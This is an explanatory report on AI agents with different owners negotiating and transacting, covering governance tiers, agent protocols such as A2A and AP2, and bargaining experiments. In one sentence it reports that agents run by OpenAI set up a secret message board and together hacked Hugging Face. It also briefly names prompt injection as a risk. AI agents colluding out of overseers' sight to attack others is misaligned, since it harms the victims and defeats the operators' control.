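# AI agents that deal with one another: negotiation, competition and safety in open markets

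## What it means for agents with different owners to meet

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, planning a step, taking it, observing the result and acting again. Companies use agents to answer customers, read documents and bargain with suppliers, and consumers use them to search, book and shop. When both sides of a deal use agents, software programs with different owners have to negotiate with each other. Researchers treat these encounters as a separate subject because nobody is in charge of the whole exchange, and most methods of controlling an agent require somebody to be.

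Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a demonstration that the IT services company built around a hotel called the Seabreeze Inn. The inn has its own agent. Instead of accepting the listed price, a traveller can send a personal agent, which Cognizant calls a private steward, to seek a better one.

The traveller is the steward's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, and the inn is the other agent's principal. For each principal, the other's agent is the counterparty agent. Each agent also has an operator, the party that deploys it and can configure, watch and stop it. A hotel that sets up its own booking agent is both principal and operator. With a consumer assistant, different parties usually fill the two roles, because the user sets the task while a company such as OpenAI or Meta runs the software.

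The traveller has a highest price they would pay, and the inn has a lowest price it would accept. Economists call these limits reservation prices and the gap between them the surplus, which a deal divides between the two sides. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) gives the example of a seller who lists a holiday package at $1,050 but would accept $910, and a buyer who would pay up to $1,000, so the surplus is $90. Each side wants to keep its limit secret. Cognizant does not trust language models with these limits, since an agent might reveal its principal's limit or agree to more than its principal allowed. In its design, the agents only find each other and talk, while an ordinary program with fixed rules receives both limits in confidence and sets the price halfway between them, here $955, which the buyer can still refuse. Cognizant concedes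 that without something like this program, agents that settle binding prices for people are "not practical yet".

### One loop, then two

The steward's work has three repeating steps, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, label plan, act and observe. To plan, the language model reads its instructions and the record so far and writes out what to do next, for instance to ask the inn for its Friday rate. A surrounding program, the harness, then turns that text into a real message, click or payment. The harness also feeds the outcome back to the model as fresh text, and the model plans again. It can pause at a checkpoint until a person approves. Without this loop Reid and colleagues do not count a system as an agent at all. (They add that words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe the output an agent produces and imply nothing about humanlike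 understanding behind it.)

When two of these loops are connected, the steward observes what the inn's agent writes, and the inn's agent observes the steward's reply. Suppose the inn has instructed its agent to lower the price slightly whenever a customer hesitates, and the traveller has instructed hers to hesitate until the price stops falling. Each instruction is sensible, but together they push every booking down to the inn's reservation price. The inn never decided to charge that price, and no one could have predicted it from either set of instructions alone.

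This is why Reid and colleagues treat linked agents as one system, whose behaviour cannot be fully predicted from any single agent's design. Agents can affect each other without conversing, for example by reading and writing the same file or adjusting prices in the same shop. The Gradient Institute, the Australian research body where Reid and colleagues work, had already made the point in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025): "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

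That earlier report dealt with agents inside one organisation, so agents can cause trouble even when they share an owner. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code already start several worker agents and give each a part of the task. In July 2026 large groups of agents, all run by OpenAI, set up a secret message board and together hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express.

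Still, a single owner can rewrite both agents' instructions, make them exchange filled-in forms instead of prose, test the pair before release, read both logs and switch both off. The traveller can do none of this to the inn's agent. The traveller and the inn also have different interests, at least over the price, whereas a company's own agents normally work on the same job. And some mistakes become harder to undo. Once the steward has committed to a booking or handed over personal data, the traveller needs the inn's cooperation, a contract clause or a court to reverse it, which happens at human speed.

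Software traded with other firms' software long before language models. In online advertising, programs for advertisers and publishers bid against one another in auctions that an exchange clears in milliseconds, and Reid and colleagues point to Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max as products that already set bids and move budgets automatically. Trading programs in securities markets send orders to an exchange, which matches them by its rules and can halt trading with circuit breakers when prices move too sharply. So neither machine speed nor unplanned interaction is new. But those programs send only prices, quantities and instructions to buy or sell. Natural language lets the steward and the inn's agent bargain over breakfast, a late checkout or a cancellation term that no one put into a form beforehand. It also lets them misread each other, bluff, reveal a budget, or pass on a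 prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Reid and colleagues consider the ways in which free-form messages can go wrong essentially unlimited, and they rate fixed formats among the most valuable controls. Fixed formats, however, remove some of the flexibility that made language models attractive for the job. Cognizant's demonstration combines the two approaches by using natural language for the search and code for the money.

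### Three tiers of common rules

How much it matters that two agents have different owners depends on what else binds them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The Australian government commissioned their report, which appeared in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

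Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own chain of claims-processing agents. The insurer can trust each agent because it knows where the agent came from, and it can apply every available control itself. Buying the model from a vendor does not change the tier, because the vendor and insurer are then jointly deploying the same agent.

Federated governance begins when several organisations each keep their own agents but accept a shared framework. The framework includes contractual terms on matters such as liability and disputes, and technical standards for message formats, identity systems and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries work within rules from the International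 Civil Aviation Organization. The participants can write the rules together, or an intermediary such as a marketplace can impose them, as Walmart did in October 2026. According to the Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, Walmart announced that each agent would have a separate profile inside the customer's account. The customer approves every purchase by default but can let the agent spend up to a limit (Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200). Agents may not see card details or change the payment method, and Walmart will block those that break the rules.

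In an open environment there is no shared authority or agreed set of rules, so each side has to start from distrust and verify what it can. A company can respond by restricting its agent to a narrow task with strict procedures, or it can give the agent more freedom and rely on voluntary standards, such as public registries that confirm an agent's identity or record its reputation. Reid and colleagues describe that infrastructure as largely immature. Even so, people have used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026, in open environments to check in to flights and work through companies' customer-service systems, with no prior list of acceptable counterparties.

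A company's classification of its system can also become wrong without the company changing anything. The company might build a service agent for human customers, govern it carefully and classify the system as under singular governance. If a customer then sends an AI browser or an OpenClaw agent to talk to the service agent, the system contains an agent that the company does not control. Reid and colleagues warn that this brings in the failures of the higher tiers. The arrangement counts as federated if the company can identify the customer and rely on her to keep to its terms of use, and as open if it cannot.

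That line is hard to draw in practice. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, which Meta had launched that month as a general assistant, meaning an agent that serves one user across many trades. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes the notice shoppers saw, which said that an "unauthorized AI agent" had violated conditions of use that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon therefore had a rule, but it was reportedly also frustrated that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and a shop cannot apply a rule about agents to a visitor it takes for a person. The tiers are most useful for asking who could fix a given problem. They do not measure how often problems occur, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they write about the open tier is projection, since nobody has yet observed agents taking over or writing their own shared infrastructure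 at scale.

### How far deployment has gone

The best account of business use in mid-2026 also comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups. It covers a selection of companies at one point in time and does not count deployments. Most agents worked inside the organisation on jobs where a person or a program could check the output, and coding was the main example. Companies had many agents, but deliberate coordination between them was rare. They met mainly by accident, through a shared calendar, document or codebase.

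Outward-facing agents had little autonomy. They extracted information from submitted documents, or answered customers from a handbook and declined when they found no source for an answer. Where such a system had several agents, one usually passed the whole query to another and dropped out, so only one was active at a time. Most of the startups that Reid and colleagues knew of also sold tightly scoped products.

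The two examples closest to real dealing between firms are automated on one side. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets, with human suppliers. HappyRobot's agents agree rates with trucking companies by phone and email for freight operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport, and the carriers still largely use people to answer. Reid and colleagues call adding a supplier's agent to a Pactum negotiation a near-term extension of a working system. That is a reasonable guess, but bargaining with a person who tires and has other calls to make is poor evidence for how two agents would behave.

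Consumer agents have spread faster since then. On Meta's third-quarter earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said Muse had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada, that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was $200 (Engadget, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). About a quarter of the people who set it up use it daily (Cadena 3, *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios*). These are Meta's own figures, and Meta has an interest in promoting its agent. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, at the end of September (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). In November it gave them a wallet, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan, and on 2 December it extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

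This is not yet a two-sided agent market, in which agents represent both buyers and sellers. A Muse or a dot that buys a pair of shoes is mostly dealing with a web page and a checkout. The user has to approve each wallet purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, and some companies, including Delta and United, bar purchases by agents altogether, as Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports. DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders through agents so far, according to Inc. Russia. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* describes people using agents mainly to research products, then choosing for themselves. On the selling side, brands such as Ralph Lauren have launched their own shopping assistants, according to Modern Retail's *Why the AI shopping agent wars will heat up in 2026* (2026). Buyers and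 sellers both have agents, then, but there is little sign that these agents regularly deal with each other.

Agents with different owners have met mostly in experiments. A New York Times article in The Indian Express follows 14 agents that joined an online chatroom while their owners, tech founders and investors, had dinner in New York. The host capped the session at 30 minutes, banned links and allowed agents to share only what their owners had permitted, a tiny case of federated governance. "They didn't achieve anything," one owner said, "but it was fascinating to watch them try." Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that Anthropic went further, letting agents trade real goods for 69 of its employees and later swap books for 201. Those agents represented different people, but they all ran on Anthropic models in a market that Anthropic had set up.

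Companies are preparing for agents with different owners to meet. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has consulted law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other party, and is working out when an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation and how far it should distrust the other agent. Zuckerberg has described a "Muse network" in which Muses would work together. If that means Muses belonging to different people, Meta would operate the agents on both sides. The Mitsubishi Research Institute in Japan expects agents to begin handling trade between companies in manufacturing supply chains, Mynavi News reports, because firms in those chains already do business with one another and have digital systems in place.

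## How agents find, instruct and pay one another

Two agents with different owners need a way to find each other, log in, describe a job and pay for it. Engineers can build such a connection by hand for each pair of companies, but that is slow. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising software company Adform, estimates that custom integrations for deals with platforms that sell ad space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). A shared standard for agents is called a protocol, and it sets the format and order of the messages they exchange.

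In March 2026 Google explained the main protocols by building up one example, which @IT retells in *MCP、A2A、UCP、AP2……乱立するAIプロトコル、どこでどう使うべき？*. An agent that manages a restaurant's kitchen checks the stock, asks another agent for today's wholesale price of salmon and then places an order. If the second agent belongs to a fish wholesaler, the restaurant and the wholesaler are the two principals.

### Opening a task

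The kitchen's agent asks for the price through the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and transferred it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes an exchange between a client, here the kitchen's agent, and a remote agent, here the wholesaler's.

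The client first fetches the wholesaler's agent card, a short file normally kept at a fixed path on the wholesaler's web domain. The card gives the agent's name and provider, the addresses where it takes messages, the protocol version at each address and the ways a client can log in. It also lists the agent's skills, each with a description, sample requests and the formats it accepts. In Google's example, the only skill is checking current wholesale prices. To find the card this way, the restaurant must already know the wholesaler's domain. Private registries can also supply cards, but A2A has no standard way to search them, so the restaurant's agent can't use the protocol alone to find every fishmonger in town.

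Next the client logs in by one of the methods on the card, all of which websites already use. It might present an API key, a secret string that the wholesaler has issued to the restaurant, or a temporary token from a login service under the OAuth 2.0 standard. With mutual TLS, the computers at both ends present certificates. Somebody therefore usually has to open an account or issue a credential before the agents can exchange their first message.

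The client can now send its question. Simplified, and modelled on a sample request in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, the message looks like this:

```
POST /message:send
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer (login token)

{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-41",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "What is your price for 20 kg of salmon, delivered on Friday?" }
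    ]
  }
}
```

The first three lines contain the action, the protocol version and the proof of login. The role "user" marks the side making the request, even though that side is a program. Each part of a message can hold text, a file or structured data. A2A therefore standardises the format of messages but not their content, so agents can send whatever their language models produce.

The wholesaler's agent can reply at once, or it can open a task, a job with its own identifier that both sides can track. A new task is "submitted" and then "working". If the agent needs to know whether the kitchen wants whole fish or fillets, it switches the task to "input required" and waits. If it needs a permission or a credential, it switches to "authorisation required". *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started, gives an example of an agent that pauses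 this way before restarting a live payments service. A task ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", after which it accepts no more messages.

The kitchen's agent can wait for the answer, check the status from time to time, receive a stream of updates or leave an address for a notification. The finished quote arrives as an artifact, A2A's word for any output, such as a document or a table of data. The kitchen's agent sees only what the wholesaler's agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. This keeps the wholesaler's reservation price private, but it also prevents the restaurant from checking how the wholesaler's agent arrived at the quote.

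Version 1.0 also lets clients list their open tasks. Previously, a client that lost a task's identifier lost the work, according to the Agentic AI Foundation guide. The new version changed the message format so much that older programs need a compatibility mode to read it. The official JavaScript toolkit reached 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification froze, so companies will run a mixture of versions for some time.

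### Tools and agents

In Google's example, the kitchen's agent also has to read the restaurant's stock database, which it does through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 as a standard way to connect an agent to tools and data. The agent can also use MCP to look up recipes and send email, without custom code for each service.

The cloud data company Eon uses both MCP and A2A. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), Eon engineer Rachel Neriya Schifter distinguishes the two protocols by which side decides what an answer means. An MCP server returns rows of data for the requesting agent to interpret, while with A2A the remote agent interprets the data itself. A supplier could publish its price list through MCP, but with A2A its agent would work out which grade of salmon the kitchen meant and whether the van could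 come on Friday, then send a quote.

According to The Information's *Panel Recap*, Rao Surapaneni of Google Cloud said that MCP "works great" for a developer or department with full access to its data and tools, and that A2A is for work that crosses between organisational silos. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, does not follow this rule of thumb. Its sample agents for buying and selling ads deal with one another mainly over MCP and use A2A for conversational queries. A seller can thus offer its agent to outsiders as if it were another tool.

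The Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP, now hosts A2A too. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) first reported the move in August, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) confirmed it on 27 August. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which already owned A2A. The project says it made the move because neutral governance prevents any single vendor from controlling the standard. The message format did not change.

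### From a quote to a receipt

Once the wholesaler has quoted $18 a kilogram, A2A is of little further use. None of its eight task states marks an offer or an acceptance, and "completed" means only that the wholesaler's agent has finished quoting. To buy the fish, the kitchen's agent needs a commerce protocol or a checkout made for people.

Google and Shopify back the Universal Commerce Protocol, or UCP. It standardizes each request and response in a purchase, so an agent can order from ten suppliers without a custom integration for each. A supplier publishes a UCP profile at a fixed path on its domain, much like an agent card. The kitchen's agent reads the profile, finds the catalogue and sends a checkout request listing the items to buy. The agent and supplier can exchange these messages over ordinary web calls, MCP or A2A, so a supplier can use UCP without adopting A2A.

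OpenAI and Stripe back a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, or ACP. OpenAI launched it in 2025 together with a checkout inside ChatGPT, through which users could at first buy single items from Etsy sellers. Stripe processed the payments, but OpenAI made the protocol open source, so a merchant could in principle use another processor, as McConnon explains in *AI shops, so you don't drop*. (IBM had an unrelated ACP, the Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A that summer.)

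The two protocols do much the same job, but they began differently. OpenAI already had shoppers and built its protocol around its own chat window, while Google began with a standard that many companies' agents could use. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, said on an IBM podcast that OpenAI wanted to become "the front door to commerce" and that Google was trying to be "the protocol player". Neither has won, and in spring 2026 most payment companies were building for both UCP and ACP first, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce*. On 1 December, Edwards (2026) still described the field as a "land grab in progress" in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*. Edwards runs two companies in the identity business, so he has a stake in the outcome.

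Card payments normally rely on a person to enter a card number and press a button. When an agent pays instead, a wholesaler cannot tell whether a chef wanted 20 kilograms of salmon or the agent misread a request for 2. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

A mandate is more useful than a note from the agent because it is signed. Software that holds the chef's secret key computes a code from the key and the exact text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if someone changes 20 kilograms to 200. If the chef is at her desk, she can sign the final order. If she wants the agent to buy while she is cooking, she has to sign limits instead, such as up to $400 of salmon this week, and the wholesaler or the payment company must check that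 the order falls within them. The last message in the purchase is a receipt, which the agent can file with the mandate so that a person can compare the two later.

AP2 works on top of the other protocols. Developers can add it to A2A as an extension, and UCP has its own extension for AP2 mandates. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) describes these mandates as "strong cryptographic evidence of the user's consent to purchase". This is accurate if "consent" means consent to the limits, but a mandate for up to $400 does not show that the agent chose well within that limit. If the wholesaler sees the mandate before quoting a price, it also learns roughly what the restaurant's reservation price is. The signature shows only what the chef approved and does not determine who bears the loss when the agent buys the wrong thing.

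### Buying without a protocol

An agent can do all of this without any protocol. Personal agents often click through websites and apps as a person would, according to Qazinform's *Meta joins efforts to set new standard for AI agents*. The model works from the text or an image of each page and picks links or fills in fields until it reaches the checkout. The main advantage is that the shop does not have to do anything. But the agent may break when the shop redesigns a page, and a shop may mistake the agent for a human visitor, which was part of Amazon's complaint about Muse.

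Meta is now working on an alternative with the software company Sierra and partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Under their Personal Agent Protocol, a customer permits her agent either to read her account with a company or to change it, and the company limits what the agent can do. The agent then connects directly to the company's website, its data interface or its own agent. Meta and Sierra planned to publish a first version in October 2026 and to add payments that hide the card number in a later extension. Shopify and Stripe also each back one of the rival commerce protocols, which suggests that they do not yet know which standard will last.

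Agents can also use email and the telephone. In Google's example, the kitchen's agent can write to suppliers through an ordinary mail service, and either a person or an agent may read the supplier's inbox. chiefmartec's *Buyer-side agents are the real disruption* (2025) describes salespeople who receive a growing number of calls from buyers' agents. A salesperson who hangs up may lose the sale to a competitor who takes the call. chiefmartec expects this to be a short stage before agents deal with each other directly.

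If two voice agents spoke by phone, each would turn the other's speech into text, pass the text to its model and speak the reply. They would use plain English instead of a protocol, and would have no card, login or task number. If one agent said "fifteen" and the other heard "fifty", they would have no structured field to check the number against. HappyRobot's freight agents mostly talk to people, who can ask them to repeat a number.

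### What a valid message leaves out

Eon has tested A2A on real work. Its assistant, Buzz, answers employees' questions by passing them to about twenty specialist agents inside one service. Two of these agents had to move out of that service, and Eon also wanted customers to be able to connect their own agents, whose code Eon would never see. A2A handled this well. A customer pastes in a web address and a credential, and Buzz reads the agent card and can then send the next question to the new agent.

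A2A did not, however, carry the identity of the person asking. This matters because teams may define a term such as "active customer" differently, and because employees have different rights to see data. Eon's engineers worked around this by putting the user's identity in a field that A2A provides for grouping messages into conversations. This works because Eon controls both ends of the exchange. Version 1.0 of A2A advises clients not to fill in that field themselves unless they know how the other side will process it, and a restaurant would not know this about a wholesaler.

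A2A instead relies on the login to establish identity, as the software vendor API7 explains in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. But a login may identify only the restaurant's software, so the wholesaler would not know whether the request came from the head chef or from a trainee with no authority to spend.

The bigger gap for Eon was provenance, meaning where an answer came from. If an agent reports that "tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week", a second person cannot check the number without knowing which data and which definition of success the agent used. Eon wrote its own A2A extension to send these details with the answer. A2A has no public registry that explains what extensions mean, so other companies' agents cannot interpret this one unless someone programs them to. Schifter would choose A2A again, although she writes that it "added failure modes rather than removing them". Her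 account covers one company, which still uses version 0.3 and runs most of the agents itself. Both gaps would be harder to fill between companies that do not share engineers.

Other omissions matter more when the two sides have opposing interests. An agent card can carry a digital signature, which lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it names. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* warns that this doesn't prove the agent is safe or reliable. A dishonest wholesaler can sign its card, move every task through the right states and still sell farmed salmon as wild. The card is also partly an advertisement, because software like Buzz chooses agents based on their descriptions of themselves. Registries and reputation systems are meant to supply the missing trust. Even a valid message can also contain a prompt injection.

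It can also be hard to prove afterwards what an agent promised. Suppose the wholesaler's agent promises delivery on Friday and the fish arrives on Monday. The restaurant has a log of the conversation, but the wholesaler can claim that the restaurant made it up. *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, argues that existing protocols protect the connection and authenticate the caller but don't produce evidence that the other side cannot later deny. It proposes that agents sign each message, give it an expiry date and state how the recipient may use the contents. The proposal is still a draft, so for now the restaurant would have to rely on its own records.

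### How many companies use the protocols

MCP is in wide use. By February 2026 its toolkits were getting 97 million downloads a month and developers had published more than 10,000 servers, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*. The download figure is not a count of users, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba all launched agent platforms in September 2026, and AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* calls MCP "the only surface on which they converge". The paper mentions A2A support only for Huawei.

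The evidence for A2A is weaker. The Linux Foundation announced in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported it, and that companies in supply chains, insurance and finance were running it in production. In August the project still gave the figure as "over 150". An organisation can support a standard without using it, and the announcement does not separate the supporters that use A2A from those that do not. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, which makes it easy to adopt but does not show how many of their customers use it.

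*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue from the directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers that publish an agent card, of which 258 pass the directory's checks against version 1.0. The pass rate is doubtful, because the directory fails cards for using a field that, according to the Agentic AI Foundation guide, version 1.0 introduced. The count of 421 is more useful, but a published card shows only that an agent is on offer, and the agent may never have had a customer.

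In November 2026, a picture caption in Rijo's article on A2A gave a much lower figure, stating that "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". The caption does not name the 22 firms or define "use", so the firms could be model makers, cloud companies or advertising businesses. The figure is not a sound basis for an adoption rate. It also does not contradict the Linux Foundation's 150, because a company can support a standard without using it.

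The advertising industry is developing agents to trade with one another, but they are not yet doing so. The agency groups WPP and Omnicom are testing agents that buy ads, while CNN and News UK are building agents that sell them, according to Digiday's *58% of ad execs expect agentic buying to hit scale*. The 58% is the share of 50 European executives who expect ad buying by agents to be in regular use or at scale within a year. But of the 47 who answered a question about their present systems, 36 had either no agent system in daily use or one that people still direct or plan alongside. The industry also has two competing agent protocols, AAMP and AdCP, and Schlosser says neither runs at scale.

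## How two agents bargain and who gets the better deal

A deal can benefit both principals only if the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, and bargaining then decides how much of the surplus each side gets. If s is the seller's reservation price, b is the buyer's and a is the seller's share of the surplus, the price p is

p = s + a(b − s)

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a used desk and a buyer would pay up to $70, so the surplus is $30. If the seller gets half of it (a = 0.5), the price is 40 + 0.5 × 30 = $55 and each side gains $15. If the seller gets 70% (a = 0.7), the price is $61, so the seller gains $21 and the buyer $9. The buyer can't tell that she got the smaller share unless she learns that the seller would have accepted $40.

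Cognizant's pricing program splits the difference, which fixes a at 0.5. When agents bargain freely, a depends on what information each of them has. A seller's agent that finds out the buyer would pay up to $70 can ask for $69 and refuse to move. The value of a also depends on each side's alternatives, since a buyer who can get a similar desk elsewhere for $50 won't pay $55 for this one.

Delay shrinks the surplus. A buyer who waits for a desk has to work without one, and a seller has to store it. Economists represent this loss with a discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. Each extra round of offers multiplies the value of the deal by δ, so an agreement in round t is worth δ^(t−1) times as much as the same agreement in round one. With δ = 0.9, the desk's $30 surplus is worth $27 in the second round and $24.30 in the third. If the two sides settle on $55 in the third round,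 each gains the equivalent of $12.15 instead of $15.

Patience also affects the split. Suppose the buyer makes one offer and, if the seller refuses, the seller makes a final one. The seller can then ask for almost $70, because the buyer's only alternative is to go without. A patient seller with a δ of 0.9 values this gain of $30 at $27 today, so the buyer has to open with $67. An impatient seller with a δ of 0.4 values it at only $12 and would take $52 now. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein extended this reasoning to bargaining with no final round. In his model the more patient side gets more, and two rational bargainers who know everything about each other agree at once. Real bargainers don't know each other's limits, so they spend rounds finding out what they are.

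### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best test so far of how agents bargain over people's real belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then took turns in the office chat program, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They had no negotiation protocol and could not consult the employees.

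Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People later exchanged the goods from only one market, which was all-Opus. Its agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got a participant a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

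The parallel markets let Anthropic compare prices for the same item. An Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent did, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so each difference is around 12 or 13% of a typical sale. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. The clearest case is a broken folding bicycle, which a Haiku agent sold for $38 and an Opus agent sold to the same buyer for $65. In the all-Opus market, the buyer's agent had announced at the start that it could spend up to $100.

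Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference that the buyer's model made to the price of the same item. The two groups of deals probably contained different goods, so the $2.45 figure is safer to use.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage, but the survey supports this only weakly. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant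 by the usual test. Some participants may therefore have noticed, but not reliably, even though the survey showed them their results from all four markets.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had little effect. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the remaining difference of about a dollar could have been chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

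The volunteers in this pilot all came from one company, were spending money the company had given them, and knew they would meet the other side at the office. One told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". A company that sells to strangers has different motives. Anthropic also sells the stronger model, so it has an interest in showing that a better model is worth having. The random assignment of models still makes the price effects fairly credible for this group.

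### Overspending by early models

Older models produced larger gaps and some deals that made no sense for one side. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and property, using nine models from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew a wholesale cost, which a language model had estimated, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right decision was to walk away.

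Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak agent costs its user by comparing sales between two DeepSeek-R1 agents with sales in which an older or smaller model replaced one of them. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average price fell by 14.13%. When a weaker model was the buyer, the price rose by 1 to 2%. The paper describes the first result as the seller earning 14.13% less, but that figure is the fall in price. The seller's cost stays the same, so profit must fall by a larger percentage. The comparison covers 39 products and budgets for which every pair of models reached a deal. Their average price was $1.4 million, so property sales dominate the result.

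The weakest models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. DeepSeek-V3 did each in less than 1%. Some agents paid more than the retail price they could see. This tended to happen when the seller asked about the budget early and the buyer's agent answered, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary. The seller then moved its price towards the budget and the buyer's agent accepted. Other agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until they reached the 30-round limit.

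A generous budget weakened bargaining even when nobody revealed it. Agents tended to accept the first price below their limit, and those with generous budgets got discounts up to nine percentage points smaller than those with tight budgets. They seem to have treated the budget as the reservation price. But someone who lets an agent spend up to $100 on a desk may think the desk is worth only $70. Users of shopping agents now set spending limits of this kind.

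This study tested only older models, so the rates it reports are a poor guide to how agents behave now. The kinds of failure it found are still a useful checklist for testing newer models.

### Good deals, reached slowly

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is a more recent comparison, covering 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and sells it to a shop, which resells it for $60. The shop knows whether demand will be high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40, while the manufacturer knows only that both are equally likely. The agents have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and their instructions tell them to reject any deal that would lose money.

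In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time. Before any allowance for delay, they captured 95.4% of the first-best surplus, which is the most that the manufacturer and the shop could earn together if both knew the demand and chose the ideal quantity. The averages for the three tiers of models were:

| Tier | Rounds | Surplus captured | Surplus after the cost of delay | Loss-making deals |
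|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Lowest | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Nearly all the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that do not work through a problem in writing before they answer. The worst anomaly that Zhu and colleagues found had therefore almost disappeared from newer models, at least in a game where the instructions explained how to calculate profit. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weaker models add a program that checks the profit before the agent accepts a deal.

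Across all tiers the agents needed 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. A rational shop that moves first makes an offer that reveals its demand, and the manufacturer accepts at once. A rational manufacturer that moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand shop would take. If the shop refuses, the manufacturer learns that demand is low, and the two settle in the second round. Models playing the manufacturer instead opened with about 60 units, the average of 80 and 40, which is the wrong quantity for either kind of shop. They then reached a sensible quantity through further offers and refusals.

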